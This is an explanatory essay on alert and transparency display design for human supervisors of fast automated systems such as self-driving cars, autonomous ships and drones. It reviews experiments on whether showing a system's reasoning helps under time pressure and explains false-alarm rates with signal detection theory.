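# Alert design for human supervisors of fast automated systems

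## What does an alert tell a supervisor that a view of the computation does not?

In supervisory control, a machine does the moment-to-moment work of a task while a person, the supervisor, sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when something goes wrong, sometimes by taking over. Supervisors include airline pilots using autopilot, drivers of cars that steer and brake for themselves, officers on the bridges of automated ships, and remote operators who look after several drones.

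In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation demands more skill of the people who oversee it while their skills fade from lack of practice. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, finds that these observations still hold forty years later. She summarizes the problem as the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She cites a study that found 26 accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing and to work with it correctly.

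An alert is an unprompted signal that an event needing attention or action is happening or about to happen. A view of the computation shows what the system is working with, such as the objects it has detected, the scores it has given them, and the paths it has calculated. The view contains far more information than the alert, but it can be less useful to the supervisor, usually because there is too little time to interpret it.

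### The time budget

The time budget is the time between an alert and the last moment when action can still prevent harm. In that time, the supervisor has to notice the alert, understand what it refers to, decide what to do and do it, and the machine has to respond. A car, for example, takes time to stop after the driver presses the brake.

In a hypothetical example, a driver has 8 seconds before an event. Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, plus the car's response, take 7 seconds in total, which leaves 1 second spare. If the designer adds a panel that shows the system's reasoning and the driver spends 3 seconds reading it, the total rises to 10 seconds and the car finishes its response 2 seconds too late.

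A good display may help the driver understand and decide faster, which the sum does not include. It would have to save at least 2 of the 3 seconds it takes to read (7 + 3 − 2 = 8) for the driver to finish in time, and all 3 for the driver to be no slower than with the alert alone. Much of the argument about showing people a system's workings is about whether real displays save that much time.

Researchers propose time budgets of the same order for cars. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), on handing control back to the drivers of semi-autonomous cars, recommends 8 seconds in simple surroundings, where the shortest option was 4 seconds.

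There is also some direct evidence that adding meaning to an alert slows reactions. In the experiment reported in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026), drivers reacted fastest to a bare red warning icon. They reacted more slowly when the display added an instruction or information, with no reliable difference between the two. The researchers suggest that people need time to decode a meaningful message, but acknowledge that the red icon may have been faster because it was familiar, while the other displays were new to all participants. The experiment found no overall effect on takeover time or acceleration, so a fast first reaction is weak evidence that a driver will also finish sooner.

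### One cyclist, five displays

Suppose an automated car is driving through a town at 50 km/h and a cyclist ahead is rolling towards the kerb, about to cross. The car's software works in stages. Sensors return measurements, a detector picks objects out of them and scores each one, and a predictor calculates where each object may go. A designer can show the driver the output of any stage or turn it into a message. The numbers in the table are invented.

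| What the driver gets | Decision it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor returns: camera pixels, and the distances that radar and laser scanners measure | Whether the sensors work, and whether something is out there that the software has failed to pick out | What the object is, where it is going, whether it matters |
| Detection score: "cyclist, 0.9" | Whether to rely on the system's identification of the object | Movement and time |
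| Predicted paths: crosses 0.7, stops at the kerb 0.2, turns away 0.1 | Whether to get ready, for instance by slowing early | Which path the cyclist will take, and what the driver should do about it |
| "Cyclist crossing, 4 seconds" | Whether to act now, and whether to brake, steer or sound the horn | How certain the prediction is, what else might happen, whether the car is already braking |
| "Brake" | Whether to obey | The reason, the position of the hazard, any alternative to braking |

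Further down the table, the software does more of the interpreting and the driver less. The alert leaves out the uncertainty shown in the predicted paths. If 0.9 and 0.7 were true probabilities (detection scores often are not), the chance that a cyclist is there and will cross would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The alert "Cyclist crossing" has the same wording at 0.63 as it would at 0.99. The lowest probability at which an alert should sound depends on false-alarm calculations.

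Chen, Procci and colleagues reviewed the research on displaying uncertainty for a US Army Research Laboratory report, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They concluded that numerical probabilities confuse people and that designers should consider ranges or confidence limits instead. In one of their examples, a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same rise expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks fivefold.

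The "4 seconds" in the alert also overstates how long the driver has to react. At 50 km/h the car covers about 56 metres in that time and needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking (7 m/s²), so the driver has to start braking within about 3 seconds. A driver who is watching the road can do that, but one who has to look up from a phone and work out what is happening may not, whatever the display shows. In that case, only the car's own response can help.

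The alert "Brake" leaves the driver the least to work out, because somebody has already made the decision. But if a lorry is close behind, steering round a cyclist might be safer, and the driver cannot tell from the command alone whether braking is the right choice.

The detection score, the predicted paths, the alert and the command all depend on the detector, so none of them appears if it misses the cyclist. The driver then has only the view through the windscreen and, if the car displays them, the raw sensor returns.

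### Event warning, explanation, low-level detail

An event warning describes something about to happen outside the system, such as a cyclist crossing the road. An explanation gives the system's reasons for acting, such as that the car braked because its software predicted that the cyclist would cross. Low-level detail is the information the system uses internally, such as sensor returns, detection scores and candidate paths. A warning can be useful without giving a reason, but someone has to infer the reason from low-level detail.

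People confuse the three partly because "transparency" is used for all of them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report concerned mainly with military operations, divides the term in two. Display transparency provides a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, while explainability covers the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation after the fact. Both require that a person understand the system, which usually takes a designed summary of what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen.

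Low-level detail can fail that test badly. MYCIN, an early rule-based medical expert system, explained its conclusions with what was essentially a trace of its reasoning. The trace helped people's trust and insight, but it rested on a narrow idea of what a person wants from an explanation. The National Academies report borrows the word "soliloquies" for the extreme case, in which a system sets out the entire process behind its conclusion. A soliloquy gives people more low-level detail than they want, at worst in terms they do not understand.

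Even if drivers do better with the car's planned path drawn on the windscreen, showing them raw detection scores may not help. Similarly, explanations might raise trust even if nobody can use one in 4 seconds.

### Situation awareness and the SAT model

Most research on these displays starts from situation awareness. Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies report quotes, has three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. For example, the driver sees a bicycle at the kerb, realises that its rider has not looked round, and expects the rider to be in the lane in a few seconds.

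Chen and colleagues applied the scheme to the machine. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, sorts what an interface can show about an automated agent into three levels:

- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the actions it proposes. The car is holding 50 km/h and will stay in its lane.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions, with the constraints that shaped it. The car is not slowing because its software rates the cyclist as likely to stop.
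- Level 3 is the projected outcome, with its likelihood and uncertainty. The car will probably pass a metre clear of the cyclist.

In Endsley's account, awareness is the cumulative result of the levels. Chen and colleagues, who built the best-known model of transparency, treat their levels as separate aspects and say that not all three may be necessary. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasoning.

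A display can convey the software's reasoning, which is Level 2 information, without text. Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell for an operator who chooses among several unmanned vehicles on a map. The size of each icon shows how soon the vehicle could reach the target, and its opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator can see at a glance why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle, which lacks the right equipment.

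"Cyclist crossing, 4 seconds" gives only part of Level 3 of the SAT model. It projects what will happen but leaves out the uncertainty that SAT includes with the projection. It also omits Level 1 altogether, so the driver does not learn whether the car is going to brake. Adding two words, as in "Cyclist crossing, 4 seconds, not braking", would give the driver both the agent's action and the projected outcome. "Brake" fits the model awkwardly because it instructs the person, while SAT describes the agent. SAT has no separate level for raw sensor returns.

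SAT classifies content, but a screen can carry all three levels and go unread. An alert arrives unasked and singles out one item on display as needing attention now. Supervisors need that help because they judge their own awareness poorly, and someone who does not suspect a problem has no reason to check a display. Endsley reports that a meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between objective measures of situation awareness and people's own ratings of it. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that the car's Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency.

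### Catching errors, and finding time to read

One reason to give supervisors detail is that an alert depends on the system that issues it, and a supervisor who receives only conclusions cannot check them. According to the National Academies report, Endsley and the aviation psychologist Christopher Wickens both see value in showing which parts of the situation, down to the raw data, a system has taken into account, because people can then recognise its limits and biases. This matters more for systems that learn from data. Endsley points out that machine learning leaves no distinct rules to inspect, and that even developers often do not know which features of a scene a system is using. Such a system can also change over time, so that a supervisor's understanding of it becomes outdated.

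Chen and colleagues add that transparency should not always be expected to raise trust. Information that reveals a system is unreliable ought to lower the supervisor's trust in it, and the supervisor should then override it more often when it is wrong. A driver who gets only the word "brake" has no basis for adjusting their trust.

The argument against showing more detail is that it takes up the operator's attention. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information, since the operator has more to process, although later experiments disagree on whether it does. In a car, the driver also has to look away from the road, where the best evidence about the cyclist is. The National Academies committee holds that people generally cannot absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high. Tasks are often automated to reduce workload, and asking the operator to check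 a stream of scores adds some of it back.

The two cases largely concern different events. When the system detects the cyclist, it alerts the driver quickly, and further detail adds little that the driver could use within 4 seconds. The driver gets no alert if the system misses the cyclist, and so needs some other sign of the miss. The value of live detail therefore depends on how many dangerous events the system misses and whether a person can recognise a miss from the display in time to act.

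### Before, during or after the event

The National Academies report describes the view of researchers who think people in demanding, time-constrained military settings will be too overloaded to review an AI system's performance as it happens. On this view, supervisors should instead learn how the system works beforehand, in training, planning and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings and reviews.

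A plan agreed in advance can give an operator much of the information a display would. Suppose an operator sends out a survey drone with instructions to fly for 20 minutes to an area, search it for another 20, and then either stay over whatever it has found or come home. Twelve minutes in, without a single message, the operator knows roughly where the drone is, why it is going there and what it will do next, which covers all three levels of SAT. The drone only has to report changes to the plan. A review afterwards helps more slowly. If it shows that a car's detector loses cyclists against a low sun, the finding comes too late for that drive, but on the next bright evening the driver will know to look for cyclists near the sun.

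Endsley and others draw the opposite conclusion from the fact that learning systems change. They argue that if a supervisor's mental model is likely to be outdated or incomplete, preparation will not be enough and the display has to supply what is missing in real time. The committee takes a position between the two. In fast-moving settings, it expects explanations mainly to improve the mental models people bring to future events, and decisions in the moment to rely on real-time display transparency.

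Unfamiliar failures are hard to prepare for when supervisors see the details in planning and review instead of while the system is running, because planning covers failures that somebody foresaw and review covers those that have already happened. If a detector fails on a type of cargo bicycle that nobody tested it on, neither will have prepared the driver. The system keeps driving with an internal picture that no longer matches the road, and no alert sounds. Researchers call this a silent failure.

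*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment that puts drivers in this position. The researchers programmed a simulated car to follow a path towards a side collision with a motorcycle, while a second motorcycle nearby was not on a collision course. Participants had been told that the automation was still in development and might detect objects falsely, and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely. Such a briefing gives drivers good reason to keep watching, but no information about which motorcycle to watch or when to act.

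Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether a live display can fill that gap. In a driving simulator, 48 drivers met six silent failures each. Three involved hazards in open view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three the hazard was out of sight at first, for instance a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. The drivers saw one of four versions of the windscreen:

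- no added information;
- coloured, labelled boxes around the objects that the system had detected;
- a green line showing the car's planned path over the next 3 to 5 seconds, with a shaded area for its safety margin;
- the boxes and the path together.

During a failure, the display left out the box that should have surrounded the hazard, drew the planned path through the hazard, or did both. No alarm sounded. A driver with both kinds of display might see a pedestrian with no box and a green line running through where the pedestrian stood.

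The boxes improved drivers' situation awareness the most, and the planned path raised their trust the most. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness, which is modest support for keeping some information live. The researchers split the drivers by display and by day or night into eight groups, with six people in each if the groups were equal. Every driver met six failures in one experiment and could soon have learned to look for them, whereas a commuter might go months without one. Higher trust also may not be a benefit when the car is about to hit someone.

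Still, the result suggests that drivers need to see what the system has detected and the path it is about to take while they are driving, though explanations and most low-level detail can wait for the briefing or the review without much loss. A driver can compare a box on the windscreen with a person on the road at a glance, without knowing why the detector failed. That is an advantage over training, which has to anticipate the failure in some form. The display was also far from raw computation, since Wang and colleagues left out the numerical confidence scores to spare drivers the mental load.

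Such a display has limits even when it works perfectly. Even a working system draws no box around a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, so the missing box becomes a clue only when the pedestrian steps out. In that scenario the parked vehicle came into view at about 70 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 5 seconds. The supervisor also needs an independent view of the scene to compare with the display. A driver has one through the windscreen, but a remote operator who receives only the system's own list of objects does not.

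The display also has to match what the system has detected. It did in the windscreen experiment because the researchers scripted it that way, but this is less certain on the road. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), which concerns lane-keeping assistance in production cars, describes the dashboard's lane-detection status as a primary cue for drivers' reliance on the system. It notes that earlier research had not established whether that status accurately reflects what the system detects. If the dashboard keeps showing a lane that the camera has lost, the driver sees no missing box or conflicting path and gets no alert.

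## Does seeing the system's reasoning help when time is short?

Most research on transparency concerns people who have more time than a driver does. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical work. Nine were military, mostly drone operations and support for ground troops, and only two involved cars. In a typical experiment, everyone gets advice from the same automated system, and the researchers vary how much of its reasoning they show. They then measure how quickly and accurately people respond, how well they understand the situation, and how hard they find the work.

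The reviewers saw a promising trend in which transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding workload, at least when people were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it. Results on speed vary more across the experiments, and speed matters most when a supervisor has only seconds to act.

### Ship navigators took longer to read the reasoning

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret the display of an autonomous system that steers a ship to avoid collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four versions, which differed in how much of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data they showed.

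More transparent displays raised the navigators' awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic normally made the system's reasoning harder to understand, but the more transparent displays cancelled that effect. However, navigators took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned to do when the display included its reasoning.

A supervisor in a hurry needs those two things first. Ships respond slowly to the helm, so a navigator has to decide early and may have time for some extra reading, but the driver in the 8-second example had only 1 second to spare. The researchers advise developers to take care when extending transparency to time-critical work.

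Poor design probably doesn't explain the delay. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes observing and interviewing 11 navigators to find out what information they needed, then refining the display in workshops with five. If navigators still read this display more slowly, a panel of raw detection scores would probably do worse.

Another maritime study, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024), had more mixed results. It added layers of information about an autonomous ship's decisions. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next, but the layers did not improve awareness at every level. The researchers also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making, which is worrying because a supervisor's job is to step in.

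### Drone operators decided faster

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found the opposite effect on speed. They had 131 students complete 200 missions each. On each mission, the student chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. The weights of these factors varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's score. A decision aid, the Recommender, recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students had up to 25 seconds to accept the advice or choose the other vehicle.

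Each student used two versions of the display. The plainer one showed the recommendation and how much weight the Recommender had given each factor. The fuller one also marked which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, and used bar graphs to show how the Recommender had adjusted the scores for rain and other conditions. With the fuller display, students made correct decisions faster, accepted correct advice more often and reported less workload. The gain in speed was clear only among students who did not also see a label showing the Recommender's confidence.

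The fuller display probably saved time because it left students less to work out themselves. With the plainer one, a student checking the advice had to find the rain symbol on the map, see which vehicle it affected and adjust that vehicle's travel time. The fuller display's bar graph showed the adjusted time. The navigators, by contrast, were trying to understand a decision the system had already made, so its reasoning gave them more to read and may have saved them little calculation.

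If that is right, an explanation saves time when the supervisor would otherwise have to do the same calculation. A driver with 4 seconds before a cyclist crosses will not calculate anything, so an explanation would save little time.

Time pressure alone does not seem to remove the benefit. Tatasciore and Loft had earlier run the same kind of task under time pressure. According to a later summary by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display again helped people tell good advice from bad without slowing their decisions or increasing their workload, but it also made them more inclined to agree with whatever the system advised.

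### More accurate, but no better at catching mistakes

The 131 students in the experiment showed the same inclination. With the fuller display, they accepted more of the correct advice but did not reject more of the wrong advice, so their gain in accuracy came from accepting correct advice.

The researchers measured accuracy with two statistics from signal detection theory. H is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice they accept. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

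- Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the person tells correct advice from wrong advice.
- Bias, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how readily the person agrees overall. A negative value means a leaning towards agreement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator gets 100 recommendations, of which 75 are correct and 25 are wrong.

| | Plainer display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
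| Correct advice accepted | 60 of 75 (H = 0.80) | 69 of 75 (H = 0.92) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 25 (F = 0.40) | 10 of 25 (F = 0.40) |
| Good decisions in total | 75 | 84 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.09 | 1.66 |
| Bias, c | −0.29 | −0.58 |

With the fuller display, the operator makes nine more good decisions and scores much higher on sensitivity, but catches the same number of the system's mistakes as before. Similarly, in the real results, students' sensitivity rose and they leaned more towards agreement, but the rate at which they rejected wrong advice did not reliably change.

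The students had the means to catch more mistakes. If the Recommender overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing above the bar. If it miscalculated the effect, the graph showed the wrong number. The missing symbol was a clue like the missing box in the windscreen experiment, but the students had to compare a graph with a map instead of glancing at the road. They also could not reject advice just because they had found an error, since the Recommender made harmless errors in 10% of the cases where its advice was correct.

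How often the system fails also seems to affect how closely people examine its reasoning. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gegoff and colleagues told participants in advance how reliable the system would be. More transparency helped participants reject wrong advice from the less reliable system, but not from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants did not examine the details closely enough when they expected the system to be right. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and at telling it from correct advice.

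These results weaken the argument that more detail lets supervisors check the system. Supervisors have the least reason to check a system that is nearly always right, yet they may be the only protection left when it fails.

### Confidence labels

A confidence label is a much shorter form of transparency than a set of bar graphs, so it ought to suit a supervisor in a hurry. About half the students in the drone experiment saw a label with each of the Recommender's recommendations. The label was either "highly" confident, which the researchers had explained meant 90%, or "somewhat" confident, which meant 60%.

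The labels brought no overall benefit in accuracy, speed or workload, though students did pay attention to them. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, students rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, took longer and found the work harder. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The low-confidence label also did not help students make better use of the bar graphs, although the researchers had hoped it might.

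The choice of percentages helps explain why. With two vehicles to choose from, a recommendation that is 60% likely to be correct is still the better bet, so a student with no other information should accept it just as readily as one at 90%. The label can improve a decision only if it prompts the student to check the recommendation and the check succeeds. In an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, confidence information did help pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that study was correct only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well simply by rejecting it.

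Confidence information may also be more useful to someone who is busy. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that graded alarms helped in experiments where people had a second task, which left them less time to verify each alarm. The students in the drone experiment had no second task.

### More detail does not always help

The effect on speed is unsettled. In studies with IMPACT, a research interface for managing several uncrewed vehicles with the help of a planning agent, Mercado and colleagues found that responses took no longer when the interface showed more information, while Stowers and colleagues found that responses slowed down. However, Tatasciore and colleagues list a later publication of the Stowers study among those that found no increase in decision time.

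Bhaskara (2017) reviewed both IMPACT studies and three others in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. The two IMPACT studies also had conflicting results on uncertainty information. Participants in the Mercado study found the interface more usable when it included the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, while those in the Stowers study rated it lower when it added uncertainty. Information about uncertainty can give an operator more to do. An operator who learns that fog may affect a vehicle's speed, for example, still has to judge whether the recommended plan is the better one.

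Across the five studies, showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some cases adding more information made it worse. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, people's awareness improved when they saw the agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when the display also included uncertainty. Bhaskara suggests that too much information may overwhelm the operator.

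The type of automation can matter as much as the amount of information. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three experiments on nuclear power plant control. In the first two, operators performed better when they could see what the automation was doing to individual plant components. This benefit did not appear in the third experiment, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own separate displays.

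The third experiment changed both what the automation did and where its information appeared, so either change could explain the failure. A separate display gives the operator another place to look. In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues also found that results varied with how fully designers had built transparency information into the displays people already used. The drone experiment is consistent with that finding, since its graphs appeared on the same screen as the task.

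### Pilots with four tasks at once

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) came close to comparing an alert with a view of the computation behind it. They tested 24 US Army aviators on a desktop simulation of cockpit work. The pilots tracked a moving target, answered radio calls, balanced fuel between tanks and had 5 seconds to press a button whenever a light came on. Software estimated their workload and could take over any of these tasks.

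In half of the 10-minute sessions, the software only made suggestions. A switch turned red when it proposed taking over a task and green when it proposed giving one back. In the other half, the software moved tasks between itself and the pilot automatically. Some sessions had only the switches, while others added a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a change, and gave pilots some control over how the software made its choices. The suggestions therefore came either with or without the reasons for them.

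The researchers conclude that the panel increased workload, made the pilots worse at multitasking and reduced their awareness. They recommend leaving the panel off during demanding phases of flight and offering it in training or on request. If the data supported these conclusions, they would be strong evidence against showing a busy supervisor the system's workings.

However, most averages in the same report point the other way. Each cell in the table below has two figures, the first from sessions where the software only made suggestions and the second from sessions where it moved tasks by itself. Higher is better on the first three measures.

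| Measure | Switches only | Switches and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.64, 0.62 | 0.83, 0.76 |
| Projecting what would happen next (0 to 1) | 0.36, 0.21 | 0.54, 0.72 |
| Comprehending the current state (0 to 1) | 0.85, 0.70 | 0.82, 0.57 |
| Pilots' own workload ratings (out of 100) | 61.8, 61.1 | 59.9, 62.2 |

The report lists multitasking efficiency with a minus sign because it reverses performance scores so that a higher number always means more workload. The figures above undo that reversal. By these figures, the pilots were better at multitasking and at projecting what would happen next with the panel, but their comprehension was worse. Their ratings of their own workload did not reliably differ.

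Either the printed averages or the written conclusions must be wrong, at least for multitasking and projection. The main workload result comes from a combined analysis of ten measures. Such an analysis can more easily show that two displays had different effects than show which was better. Until the researchers resolve the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence for either side.

### A robot that gives instructions

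In *Levels of explanation* (2024), Kumar, Keidar and Edan tested what happens when a time limit is added. Sixty engineering students steered a telepresence robot around obstacles in a mock clinic. Half of them had 70 seconds for each obstacle, and the other half had no limit. Every student tried three kinds of guidance:

- Eight separate instructions, each given when the student had finished the one before, such as "Turn left 90 degrees".
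- Four combined instructions, also given one at a time, such as "Turn left and move forward".
- One sentence at the start that listed all the turns.

Students given the single sentence did worst with and without the time limit, taking longer, hitting the obstacle more often and making more wrong moves. Under time pressure, the researchers found no reliable difference between the four shorter instructions and the eight, although they had expected the four to work best. Without a time limit, eight instructions led to fewer collisions and wrong moves than four.

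The single sentence was the quickest to hear, but the student then had to remember four turns while steering. For a supervisor under pressure, getting each piece of information when needed may therefore matter more than getting less overall.

The experiment is weak evidence about whether showing a system's reasoning helps, though, because the robot gave hardly any. It told students how to steer but not why, much like the command "Brake". *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022) reports that explanations describing a situation had a more positive impact on participants than explanations prescribing an action. A person may need an instruction to steer round an obstacle, but a description to judge whether a system is right.

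### Eight seconds to turn a ship

One of these experiments, reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), had 72 psychology students avoid collisions in a simplified ship simulation. Sixteen seconds into each scenario, a decision aid advised which way to turn, and the student then had 8 seconds to pause the simulation and choose a turn. The aid gave the right direction in 28 of the 32 scenarios that needed a turn (87.5%).

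In an earlier version of the task, students followed the aid only 71% of the time, although it was right about 87% of the time. When they followed its advice, they passed the other ship at more than twice the distance. They accepted 89% of its advice to turn right but only 63% of its advice to turn left. The navigation rules they had learned favour turning right and passing behind the other ship, and the aid ignored those rules.

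For the new experiment, the researchers changed the aid so that it also accounted for the navigation rules, and told students before the task which factors it used. Students followed its advice more often and steered more safely. The explanation took up none of the 8 seconds, which supports the case for explaining a system in training or a briefing.

However, the study does not isolate the effect of the explanation, because the aid had also changed and its new advice may have agreed more often with what students already believed. Randomly assigning people to hear the explanation or not would have been a stronger design than comparing the students with those in an earlier study.

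A second experiment tested transparency during the task. Only half of the students saw an estimate of the aid's confidence next to each recommendation. The estimate did not improve trust, use of the advice or performance. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) had already described a confidence measure of this kind, linked to each scenario's difficulty.

In the second experiment, students followed the aid less on difficult problems, apparently because it made more mistakes on them and lost their trust. This also contradicted the researchers' expectation that students would rely on the aid more when they could not easily work out the answer themselves.

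The 8-second limit may be less strict than it sounds, since the students paused the simulation to enter their turn, whereas a navigator has to decide what to do while the other ship keeps moving.

### Why the reviews disagree

The most favourable summary of the field is a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens. According to Pharmer and colleagues, it found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium benefit for speed. With transparency, people also relied on the automation more and had better situation awareness. The analysis covered automation failures as well as normal operation.

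Other reviewers have been more cautious. Bhaskara found no clear answer on how much information to show, or what kind. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe another review, which examined evidence from five experiments for four models of transparency and judged it largely incomplete or inconclusive.

The reviewers were partly answering different questions. A meta-analysis estimates the average effect of adding transparency, which can be large even if some displays do harm. If transparency raises accuracy by 12 percentage points in each of three experiments and lowers it by 4 in a fourth, the average gain is 8 points. That figure gives little help to a designer deciding whether to add uncertainty information to a display that already shows reasoning. The more cautious reviewers were asking whether each additional layer of information helps, and whether the models predict the results correctly.

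They also drew on different kinds of display. Sargent and colleagues counted raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about an algorithm all as transparency. Students in the two ship experiments got no benefit from confidence ratings but may have benefited from instructions beforehand, so grouping these together can hide from a designer which kind helps.

Accuracy can also be misleading. When an aid is right more often than the person using it, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their overall accuracy. An average gain can therefore include many people who agree with the aid more often but are no better at spotting its mistakes. A supervisor whose main job is to catch failures needs a separate figure for how often people rejected wrong advice.

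### The missing comparison

None of these experiments directly compares warning people about an event with showing them low-level detail when they have less than ten seconds to respond. The table shows what four of them compared.

| Experiment | Time available | Simpler version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Up to 25 seconds per decision | Recommended vehicle and the weight of each factor | The same, plus calculated scores and the conditions behind them |
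| Kumar and colleagues | 70 seconds per obstacle, or no limit | One sentence of instructions | Four or eight instructions, one at a time |
| Vogl and colleagues | 10-minute sessions, with 5 seconds to answer each light | Switches that change colour | The same, plus a panel with estimated workload and thresholds |
| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment | 8 seconds to pause and choose a turn | Recommended turn | The same, plus a confidence estimate |

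In every row, people with the simpler version still got advice, instructions or a signal from the system. The experiments therefore show the effect of adding information to a recommendation, but not of replacing an alert with detail or making a supervisor find the danger in that detail. The fuller versions were also designed summaries, and none resembled a stream of sensor returns and detection scores.

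The drone and ship experiments also leave out much of what makes a real alert difficult. Their participants knew a recommendation was coming and were already looking at the screen, whereas a supervisor who has watched a system work correctly for an hour may be looking elsewhere.

A direct test would interrupt people who are busy with something else and give each of them one of four displays: a short warning, a designed summary of what the system is doing, its low-level detail, or the warning and the summary together. They would have 4 to 8 seconds to read the display and complete a manoeuvre. On some trials, the system would miss the danger and give no warning. The short warning would probably work best when the system detects the danger, because it is the quickest to read. The other trials would test whether anyone can use the remaining displays to notice a danger the system missed.

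## When should an alert sound?

In the cyclist example, the chance that a cyclist was there and would cross was 0.63. Whether that is high enough for an alert depends on how often such alerts would be wrong, and on how much harm a wrong alert does compared with a missed cyclist.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and threshold

An alerting system has to turn an uncertain measurement into a yes or a no. Engineers analyse this choice with signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s and began with the problem of telling real radar echoes from noise. When danger is coming, the system can alert (a hit) or stay silent (a miss). When nothing is coming, it can stay silent correctly or give a false alarm. Two rates summarize its record:

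- The hit rate is the share of dangerous events for which an alert sounds.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of safe periods in which an alert sounds anyway.

People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false, which is usually very different. The rate also means little without a unit of time. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% per minute, a driver hears one about every 100 minutes. If the system instead decides whether to sound an alert ten times a second, and each decision independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm when the situation is safe, the driver hears one about every ten seconds.

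Both rates depend on the system's sensitivity and its threshold. Sensitivity is the same d′ that measured how well the students in the drone experiment told good advice from bad. Here it is the difference between the average reading in danger and the average reading in safety, in standard deviations. The alert sounds when a reading is above the threshold.

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) uses the example of a detector with a sensitivity of 1. With the threshold halfway between the detector's average readings with and without a hazard, its hit rate is 69% and its false-alarm rate is 31%. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation cuts the false-alarm rate to 7% but also cuts the hit rate to 31%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Designers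 can move along the curve by changing the threshold, but they need a better sensor or better software to improve both rates at once.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

A supervisor who hears an alert wants to know how likely it is to be true, which is its predictive value. Bayes' rule gives the answer from the hit rate *h*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the base rate *b*, which is how often the event occurs. Alerts are true in a share *h* × *b* of all minutes and false in a share *f* × (1 − *b*), so:

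Predictive value = *hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

Suppose one minute of driving in 10,000 is dangerous, and a system has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate per minute. Its predictive value is:

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

When danger is rare, even an excellent detector can give mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of ten million minutes of driving are dangerous, and a detector with a sensitivity (d′) of about 4.65 catches 990 of them. If it also sounds in 1% of the 9,999,000 safe minutes, it gives 99,990 false alarms, so only about 1 alert in 100 is true.

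Catching the last ten events would hardly change the result. For half the alerts to be true, there can be no more false alarms than hits, or about 990. That requires a false alarm in only about 1 of every 10,000 safe minutes, a hundredth of the earlier rate.

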